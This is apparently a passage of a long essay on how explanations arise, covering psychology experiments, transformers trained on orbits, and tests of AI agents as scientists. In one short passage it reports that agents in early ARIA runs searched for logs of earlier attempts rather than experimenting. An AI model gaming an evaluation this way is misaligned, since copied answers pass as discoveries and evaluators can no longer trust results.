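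Suppose someone studies ten mushrooms, five of them poisonous. Four of the poisonous ones have red caps, but all five have a ring on the stem and none of the harmless ones do. Someone who describes each mushroom may well remember the caps, while someone who asks why each one is poisonous or harmless is more likely to notice the ring, which fits every case. Williams and Lombrozo propose that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern, so being asked to explain makes people look for such patterns. They also found that describing the items was better for learning their details.

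Sometimes every available rule has exceptions. If none of the mushrooms had rings, the best short rule would be that red caps are poisonous, and a learner would also have to remember the poisonous one with a brown cap. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation*, found in two experiments that explaining makes people worse at this kind of learning, because they look for a broad pattern and overgeneralize it. On the compression view, however, the sailor's arithmetic makes a rule that is wrong one time in ten worth having, as long as she also records the exceptions. People who explain seem to value the rule and neglect the exceptions, so they aren't simply looking for the shortest complete description.

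### The 2-4-6 task

A person who has a guess still has to find out whether it is wrong. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule, "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", after telling them that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. They could propose as many other sets of three numbers as they liked, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

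Most students first guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A student who tries 8, 10, 12 can't refute that guess, because the answer is yes whether the guess is right or not. Trying 1, 7, 13 would refute it, since those numbers fit Wason's rule but not the student's.

Six students gave the right rule on their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down for their choices. Students whose first rule was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average before announcing it, compared with eight for those who were right.

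Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases. One 19-year-old, who gave up after 45 minutes, first announced that each number is two more than the last, then that the middle number is the mean of the outer two, and then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. The last two are the same rule in different words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how someone pronounced it.

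The task is harder on people than most real problems are. Wason designed it so that the obvious guesses are all special cases of the true rule, so any example that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the rule had been "even numbers below 20 that go up by two", the same habit would have exposed the mistake as soon as someone tried 18, 20, 22. The students' mistake was to choose tests that their guess could not fail. Torricelli also tried a case that fitted his idea when he filled a tube with mercury, but the column could have stood at another height and shown that he was wrong.

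Wason wrote that his task demands the attitude Popper describes, a willingness to try to falsify one's own hypotheses. Popper's account concerns how knowledge grows, not what students do by habit, so Wason's results do not refute it. But Popper held that explanations come from conjecture and criticism, and these students were much readier to conjecture than to criticize their conjectures.

### Explanations that people only think they have

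People also misjudge which explanations they already have. In a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each that depended on its mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated the four again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't account for it.

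*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause of the illusion of explanatory depth, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. People may also fail to separate what they know from what others know. Wilson cites an experiment in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* in which people claimed to understand invented phenomena better if they heard that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was easy to get.

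Researchers usually say that explaining a zipper breaks the illusion by revealing gaps in one's account of zippers. That would be the kind of self-criticism Wason's students neglected. But in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. The ratings fell for all six devices, including the five people had not explained. In two further experiments, some people copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Wilson notes that their ratings also fell, though by less. In Wilson's own experiment, people explained six of twelve devices, and their ratings fell further for the six they had not explained.

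So at least part of the drop is a general loss of confidence. Someone who has struggled to explain how a zipper works learns that she knows less about machines than she thought, which is useful, but she may not learn what is wrong with her explanation.

### What other people add

Science can work even if individuals understand little and test their guesses badly, partly because nobody has to know a whole explanation. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that on some recent views professional scientists may not be so different. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) reports that adults have a strong sense of who knows what, and use it to find information and decide which experts to trust.

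Another part is criticism from others. Wason's experiment gives some evidence for this, since 10 of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule got it right at their next announcement, after he told them they were wrong. However, he knew the answer, and as he pointed out, nobody in real life can judge our inferences like that. A scientist's colleagues do not know the answer, but they can notice a test she has avoided, because they are less attached to her guess.

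In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, where he followed 19 research projects. He recorded the weekly meetings and interviewed the presenting scientist before and after. The meetings were one of the main places where new ideas arose. Colleagues asked questions and proposed other experiments and interpretations, which often forced the presenter to rethink the work. One discovery, about how certain cells spread into particular regions of the body, happened in a meeting Dunbar was taping.

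Scientists also get unwelcome results more often than Wason's students did. According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar found that more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results. The students whose first announced rule was wrong had heard "no" for only about 4% of their sets. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, notes that many laboratory studies found people ignoring findings that contradicted their hypotheses, while others found people concentrating on them. Discussing results at a weekly meeting at least makes the awkward ones harder to ignore.

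Dunbar's evidence has two weaknesses. He picked laboratories that were already famous for their discoveries and had no comparison group that worked without meetings, so nobody can tell how much the meetings contributed. Also, people think aloud in meetings, which makes their ideas easy to record there, but his recordings would have missed ideas that came to someone alone.

People can sometimes criticize their own explanations without help from others. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists use preregistration, which means committing to a prediction and an analysis before seeing the data, and formal models, which require them to state every assumption. He thinks scientists who treat all explanations as provisional can use these methods to guard against illusions of understanding.

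Individuals can create explanations, and so can groups. Six of Wason's students guessed and criticized their guesses without help, and Einstein gave up his own equations of 1913. But most people criticize their own ideas poorly, and groups criticize them more reliably. It is harder to say whether a group can also have an idea that none of its members had, because in Dunbar's meetings one person often proposed an idea and others changed it.

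### Whether language models only imitate

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik argued that children find out new things, whereas language models pass on what people already know. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* quotes Yiu as saying that the models "can summarize conventional wisdom" but cannot change or improve on it as a child can. In the terms Bromberger's analysis suggests, such a model transmits explanations without creating them.

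Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles* describes one puzzle in which someone has to draw a circle and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with drawing, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Among children, 85% chose the teapot, as did 95% of adults. Of five AI models, the worst chose it about 8% of the time and the best 76%.

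A random choice among three objects would be right a third of the time, so the worst model was not just guessing. It usually picked the ruler, as one would expect from a system that relies on which words go together. But the best model came within nine points of the children. Because systems from the same period varied so widely, the result can't establish a limit on everything that learns from text. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and repeating the puzzle with a current model would prove little because the answer has been in print for years.

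In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents had to work out unfamiliar physical laws, which is closer to creating an explanation than choosing a teapot is. The agents rarely succeeded on their own, but often did once a procedure made them test rival hypotheses. This weakens the claim that language models can only imitate. It also suggests that these agents share a weakness with Wason's students, who looked for an alternative only after being told they were wrong.

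### Where a new guess comes from

Nobody knows how a person arrives at a new explanation, but psychologists have identified some conditions that help. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* tested whether explaining helps people think of the right hypothesis separately from whether it helps them recognize it as right, and found that it helped them think of it. However, the study used a category-learning task, which requires people to notice a pattern in the examples in front of them rather than come up with an idea like the weight of the air.

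Analogies also help people create explanations. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, counting only those in which a scientist used other knowledge to explain or change an idea. In one, a scientist compared the Ebola virus with the herpes virus to show why Ebola was the better choice for studying a particular question. The traditional example is Ernest Rutherford, who is supposed to have pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. Psychologists have detailed models of how people carry features over from one case to the other, but these models explain much less about why Rutherford would have thought of the solar system in the first place.

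Dunbar found that scientists often could not remember the steps by which a concept had developed, even though he interviewed them while the work was going on. Recollections from decades later, including many famous stories of sudden insight, are therefore poor evidence of what happened. Nor can scientists' memories settle whether the forgotten steps were an ordinary search, as Simon thought, or something that no existing program does, as Deutsch believes. Psychologists still cannot say why one scientist thinks of the explanation when others who have seen the same data do not.

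## Whether training on prediction produces an explanatory model

On the compression view, a system that predicts the planets' movements well enough has learned why they move that way. Orbits are a good test because people already know the explanation and can look for it in the system. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation or only patterns like those Kepler described.

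### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times as massive as the Sun. They turned each system into a sequence of positions, either a week or six months apart. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers.

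The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

A network could predict this well in many ways. To find out what this one had learned, Vafa and colleagues examined its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it favors when several fit the data. Every learner needs such a bias to go beyond its data, and *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a theorem that no learner suits every task. The bias shows most clearly when the learner has few examples, so the researchers retrained the network on small new tasks, a method they call the inductive bias probe.

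The probe's simplest version concerns a walker on a line of five positions. She starts at position 1, and each move is left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take her to position 2. The researchers first train a network on long lists of moves. They then assign 0 or 1 to each position at random, give the network 100 lists labeled with the number of their final position, and see how it labels others. They do this 100 times, with new assignments each time. A network that uses the walker's position should give the two lists above the same label every time, and it should often give different labels to lists that end in different places. The probe scores these two properties separately because a network that labels every list 0 has only the first.

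The true state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from that state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state directly. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

### Five laws of gravity

The researchers then tested forces directly. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own planets, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also retrained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its outputs on new systems. Newton's law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including

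*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance, and none contains both masses. The network probably does not compute any of these formulas, since symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers. But they indicate that the network's outputs follow no single simple law. The same regression recovered Newton's law all five times from the outputs of an oracle that only looked up the two most similar known cases.

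The network had enough information to work out the forces in each test system, even if it could not learn a planet's mass from positions because mass hardly affects the orbit. Its training data included two true forces from each system, and one is enough to work out the others with an inverse-square law. The network also failed on our own planets, for which the researchers had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which removes the mass from the problem.

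### The walker and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on networks trained on the walker's moves and on others trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place tiles on a 64-square board. Each network's top-rated move was legal every time for the walker and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives some of the probe scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than noise. The LSTM is an older kind of network that updates a running memory at each step.

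| | Walker: same state | Walker: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

In Othello, training on the games left the transformer's first score about where it was and lowered the second. A likely reason is that the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. A network trained to output the whole board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. A transformer receives the full list of past moves each time, so it can work out which moves are legal without tracking every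 tile.

However, the training did teach the transformer something about the board. It could then learn to tell which player had more tiles with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training. So a network with low probe scores may still have learned something about the state, but it doesn't rely on the state when it has few examples to learn from.

### Kepler from a long memory, Newton from a short one

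Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. One problem was that this setup cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each spanning about 1.4% of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and treated each bin like a word. The network started with a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so nothing in its input indicated that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

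Liu and colleagues looked in the trained network for the combination of those numbers that best matched the true coordinate. The match had an R² of 0.86. For evenly spaced bins, that leaves a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The network predicted positions far more accurately than that, so it must have stored them more exactly in some less direct form, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is possible. But a law that depends on distance is harder to learn if distances are hard to compute.

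In smaller experiments with a simple oscillation, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33)

With ten times as many bins, a network therefore needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Bins are unnecessary if the network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors grew as the network built on its own predictions, until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct for errors. It then predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of data they tried.

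Even so, the network did not represent forces well when it received the last 100 positions. Liu and colleagues could read the size, shape and direction of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

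A network given only a planet's last two positions has to work out the effect of gravity to predict the next one, while a network given 100 positions can extend the curve. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, moving 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per step, and its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.040 toward the star, which is the acceleration due to gravity there (1) times the square of the time step (0.2²).

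The Keplerian network also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by predictive error would have picked the Keplerian one. In his blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu sees nothing wrong with this in a system made for prediction. People can predict a ball's flight without Newton's equations, perhaps by extending a parabola.

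### Whether the network uses what researchers can read from it

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, give a reason to be careful with such readings. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity almost perfectly. They then replaced the part of that activity encoding the energy with its value from another state. The prediction changed no more than after a random edit of the same size, so the network was not using the energy it represented. When they trained an output to give the highest point of the swing instead, the same edit changed the answer as expected. Energy was also readable but unused in a network that predicted a planet's next state.

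Liu and colleagues relied on readings alone, and Liao and Cao did not test their networks. The Keplerian interpretation is more doubtful than the Newtonian one. The size and direction of an ellipse stay constant along an orbit, as energy does, and the size determines the energy. The long-memory network may therefore represent the ellipse but predict in some other way. A network given two positions, however, can't predict well without computing something equivalent to the Newtonian force.

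But that network learned only part of Newton's theory. Every star in its training data had the same mass, so the force depended only on position. The network therefore could not calculate the length of a year around a star twice as massive as the Sun. If the masses had varied, it would have needed at least three positions, rather than two, to determine how strongly the star was pulling.

The two-position network should still do better on some what-if questions. If a passing body knocked the planet into a new orbit, this network could predict that orbit as soon as it had two positions from it, while the other network's input would still include positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic models to cope better with unfamiliar situations in general, but they call this speculation.

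### Who supplied the constraints

Vafa and colleagues showed that a large network could predict almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Liu and colleagues agree that prediction is not sufficient, but they also showed that a general-purpose network can represent forces without being given an equation.

A defender of the compression view could reply that Vafa and colleagues' data covered only orbits and that their training penalized long descriptions little or not at all, whereas the account of understanding as compression in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) counts a model's length as well as its errors. These points are fair, but they imply that the view does not apply to next-token training by itself.

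It is less clear whether Liu and colleagues found their constraints without using the answer. Continuous coordinates and noisy training would suit almost anything that moves, but the researchers chose the limit of two positions because in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the current position and velocity, which two positions are enough to estimate. They present the limit as the general assumption that nature follows local rules, which a scientist could make without knowing the law of gravity. But she would then have to decide between two positions and 100, and choosing by predictive error would mislead her. In Popper's terms, the researchers supplied the conjecture that only the immediate past matters, and the network learned what followed from it.

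Other researchers have supplied more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network by Lemos and colleagues that recovered the law of gravitation, but only with Newton's laws of motion built in. The method in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) keeps next-token prediction but also trains the network on the correct force, energy and angular momentum. Weaker guidance may not be enough. In *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), researchers steered a generative model toward keeping a learned quantity constant, but this did not guarantee that the paths it generated conserved energy.

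The form of the data also helped the networks. They received positions in a plane with the star at the center, whereas Brahe had recorded the direction of Mars from a moving Earth. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, fitting a Keplerian orbit to such angles already assumes that planets follow simple paths around the Sun and that the apparent motion of Mars depends partly on the Earth's. Chalmers and colleagues criticized BACON for receiving similar help from its data.

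People have inductive biases too, so a machine's need for them does not show that it can't explain. Choosing them is difficult, and according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still match biases to data largely by trial and error. Trial and error requires a score for comparing models, and for orbits, choosing by the obvious score leads to the wrong model.

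Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a different score. They would train a model to state the rule behind its predictions, check whether the rule reproduces the data, and require the rule to be simpler than the model. People could then criticize the rule. But Kepler's laws would pass this check on undisturbed orbits, so it would also need cases where Kepler's and Newton's laws make different predictions.

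### Larger models

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 outcomes. They did not tell the models that the outcome was the strength of the force.

In the published example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291, and the last position is (−20.28, −15.66). Someone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply the known outcome by its squared distance from the origin, 728, and divide by the squared distance at the last position, 657, to get 0.0000323. Most of the models' estimates were poor. Their training text contains many explanations of Newton's law, so they failed to recognize a case of an explanation they already had. The test was very small,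 though, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

Some evidence suggests that video models can learn to reproduce physical laws by training on prediction. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested models trained to predict pixels, with no training aimed at physics. Given two seconds of video, five of six reproduced all three levels of physical law in the test, including a softening effect that barely appears in the training data. Models trained from scratch on the test system fitted its data more closely but failed on unfamiliar poses and scenes that the pretrained models could handle, so broad training seems to have helped the models reproduce the laws in new scenes. But reproducing a law in video is still prediction, and the pretrained models had trouble inferring the state of a scene from a single frame.

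Many of the findings about the orbit networks may not apply to larger models. The unrelated bins were a flaw of one design, and a structure shared across subjects is more useful to a network trained on many of them. Pres and colleagues also note that general networks with more data have often made hand-built constraints obsolete. Unlike language models, the orbit networks were not trained on text containing explanations. They also never had to act after someone changed their environment, and Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn causes under that condition.

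## Whether AI systems can find explanations they were not taught

A language model that explains why planets move in ellipses may only be repeating what it has read. The same doubt applies to obscure questions, because nobody can search all of the model's training text for every paraphrase of an answer. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by inventing laws that no text describes, training models only on text older than a discovery, and examining how an agent reaches its answer.

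### Worlds with invented laws

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) describes five simulated worlds that ARIA, a British research funder, built, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five laws, all quite unlike those on Earth. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that future models can't learn them from the internet. Its agent, Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to find the laws.

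Albert runs a language model in several roles. An explorer takes the first measurements. A theorist proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. A director chooses which hypothesis to test, and a technician carries out its experiment without changing the plan. The theorist then uses the results to propose new hypotheses, and the process repeats until the director judges the theory complete or time runs out.

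Albert found all five chemistry laws with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics, and those areas included laws that no model found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

No text contained these laws, so finding them is good evidence against the claim that language models can only restate what they have read. It is less clear how many of the laws are explanations. Knowing what depends on what in the causal world meets Woodward's test, but a law that only connects two instrument readings may explain no more than BACON's formulas did.

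The scoring is also generous, since ARIA counts only the best of three runs in each world. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finding each of five laws in any one run. It finds two laws per run on average, but the best of three runs averages 2.9. ARIA also doesn't penalize wrong laws, so an agent can gain by submitting many guesses. It is stricter about partly correct laws, which get no credit. GPT and Gemini models grade the runs, but they have agreed on every run so far, and people have checked many of the results.

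In early runs, agents sometimes looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated each run from the others, since otherwise a copied answer could have been mistaken for a discovery.

Albert also has an easier job than most scientists because it starts with the information that there are laws to find, and its instruments were made for that world. Einstein had to see that gravity needed a new theory even though the old one predicted almost everything correctly. ARIA mentions the common criticism that language models can't invent new categories or hypotheses that go against accepted ideas, and regards the question as open.

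### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog). People often call this the Einstein test. Unlike a test set in an invented world, it would show whether a model could make a discovery that changed science.

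Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on everything published up to 1911 would already have his first step towards general relativity. Zahavy doubts that current language models could find Einstein's starting assumptions. Testing that would require an earlier training cut-off, such as 1906.

In a strict version of the test, the examiners would choose the discovery after the developers had submitted their design, so that nobody could tune the system to the answer. They would also remove all later knowledge from the training text. During the test, the system could ask for the result of any experiment that people could have done at the time. To pass, it would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The hardest part may be describing the problem without revealing which facts turned out to matter.

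Michael Hla has built a small model called GPT-1900 for such experiments. The training data for its standard version includes some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the published description of a stricter version. For the stricter version, Hla left out the later text and filtered the physics books for anachronisms. Such filtering is difficult. A modern edition of an 1890 textbook, for example, may have a preface that mentions Einstein.

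Hla also trained a version to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model had discovered quantum theory. The model is trained to criticize the old physics by working out why it fails, whereas Planck and Einstein also had to conjecture a replacement. The choice of observations also gives the model a hint, because physicists in 1900 had many unsolved puzzles and nobody knew which ones would overturn their theories.

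Rewards during training can also reveal the answer. If an examiner scores each attempt by how close it comes to modern physics, the model can use the scores to reach modern physics by trial and error. Success after such training would be weak evidence of discovery.

A small model's failure is also weak evidence. If GPT-1900 doesn't find relativity, it may be because it can't follow a long argument about anything. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Its base model learned from 22 billion tokens, while today's large models learn from trillions. Too little text survives from before 1900 to close that gap.

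*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. That text could include explanations of relativity, but researchers could still test the model on the neutron (1932) or nuclear fission (1938). The team also measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events are to the model. This measure could help detect whether later text has leaked into the training data, because if events of 1945 are no more surprising to a model than those of 1925, its training data probably includes text about the 1945 events.

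The model was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, according to its page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The page also lists a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of training computation, which makes failures easier to interpret. If both models fail on a problem that is new to both, such as one of ARIA's worlds, their size is a more likely reason than the age of the old model's training text. The old model's chat version is less suitable for the Einstein test because another language model judged its answers during training and could have passed on modern ideas.

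Researchers can also test full-sized models on real science. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, although a model may still recognize a famous problem. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested using a discovery too recent to be in the model's training data. Such a test stays valid only until the next model is trained, and even before then, the training data may include earlier talks or drafts that reveal part of the answer.

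### What agents do with their results

A correct answer can come from memory or luck, so Ríos-García and colleagues studied the steps AI agents took to reach their answers. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of these runs, they labeled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and recorded how the steps were connected. The connections show which hypotheses an agent tested and whether it then revised them.

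In 68% of the sampled records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never changed a belief. The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it in only 26% of the records, and in 7% it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways.

The 68% is the share of records that contain at least one lapse, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that overlooks one result in 20 would have at least one lapse in about 68% of runs with 22 results each. Some lapses are harmless. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks that mainly require following a procedure, where an agent may not need every reading, but it was still 60% on tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, where ignoring a result is much harder to justify.

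The language model that did the labeling, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three models under study. On 25 records, however, it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. A bigger limitation is that the records contain only what the agents wrote, and an agent might take a result into account without mentioning it.

The models are also old. The other two were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, so their failures are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026. The study's stronger claim is that better models had more knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but did not reason more scientifically. If that holds for newer models too, they could score higher on every test while still ignoring their evidence.

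### What happens when the evidence changes

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models on 18 questions about measurements of single cells, such as which gene identifies a type of cell or how the proportions of cell types shift. Each question came with a data file and several possible answers. They also altered each file, removing the evidence for the correct answer in one version and changing the data to support a different answer in another. An agent that relies on the data should report that it can't determine the answer when given the first version, and choose the new answer when given the second.

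The main measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy*, counts a correct answer only if the agent also follows the reversed data and, when the evidence is missing, either changes its answer or says that the data are inconclusive. The table gives percentages for five of the agents.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
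| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The agents could answer most questions without opening a file. Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, perhaps because it had less knowledge to rely on. With so few agents, this result could be due to chance.

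In one case, Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", which is reasonable on a multiple-choice test. When the researchers added the option that the data were insufficient, agents earned less than half as much credit for the original answer after a deletion. So some of these failures come from the form of the question.

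The results with reversed data are harder to explain away, because the file did support one of the options. The three Claude models chose that option in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts established knowledge, but would be expected to say so. In most of the runs where the models kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

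Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions that concern genes. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing, but with data it hardly changed. The models followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. So they could analyze the data well enough, but when they saw the real names, they often seem to have relied on prior knowledge about the genes instead.

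Albert's results come from invented worlds. Like a file with coded gene names, an invented world has no familiar answers, so an agent has little choice but to learn from its experiments. In real science, a new explanation may contradict nearly every textbook. An agent that does well in ARIA's worlds might still fail to revise an accepted theory, even when it has the decisive result.

The usual way of scoring agents may encourage this, because an agent that follows the altered data loses credit if the answer key stays the same. In almost nine out of ten comparisons, a run that followed the reversed data scored below one that did not. Language models acting as judges also wrongly marked down runs that followed the data when they had the original key, but they judged better when told to grade the use of evidence.

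### Whether the explanation improves a forecast

An agent might use its data properly and still give an explanation that adds nothing. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Predictive Credit* by checking whether an explanation helps someone predict an experiment's result. Torricelli's explanation would have passed, because without it nobody would have had a reason to expect the mercury to stand lower on a mountain.

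In one set of experiments, an agent explained why a planned change to a machine-learning program should affect its performance. A language model then forecast the size of the effect from a description of the experiment alone, from the description with the agent's explanation, and from the description with an explanation written for another case. An explanation has *predictive credit* if adding it to the description makes the forecast more accurate. If its value lies in the details of the case, it should also improve the forecast more than an explanation written for another case does.

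Ning and colleagues could not confirm such a benefit across 336 cases in three studies. The first study, in which the agents' programs learned from artificial data, was inconclusive. The second concerned programs that predict whether chemicals disturb biological processes, and its main test did not confirm that explanations made the forecasts worse. The third used 24 public datasets and missed its combined target for the content, accuracy and consistency of the forecasts.

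In the chemical study, the explanations barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the agent's explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. The explanations made the forecasts more consistent, but this was not a sign of understanding. When the model forecast the same experiment twice, the gap between its answers was 64.5% smaller with the agent's explanation and 59.1% smaller with the borrowed one.

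The forecasting model could use a good explanation when it got one. In a separate check, the researchers gave it notes on whether the underlying relation in each of 40 artificial tasks was straight or curved, which largely determines whether adding squared terms to a program will help. True notes reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and false notes raised it to 8.2. However, such a strong clue is much easier to use than a typical scientific explanation.

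Despite this result, the agents' explanations may still have been correct. The forecaster belonged to the same family of models as the agent and may have produced the same reasons without help. The borrowed explanations in the chemical study also came from a run of the same experiment with a different random start, so a sound general explanation would have suited both runs. Still, a new explanation should contain information the forecaster lacked, and these apparently contained very little. Even a good score would not have shown that the agents had found explanations, because a compact rule like Kepler's can improve forecasts without explaining anything.

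### Making agents revise their beliefs

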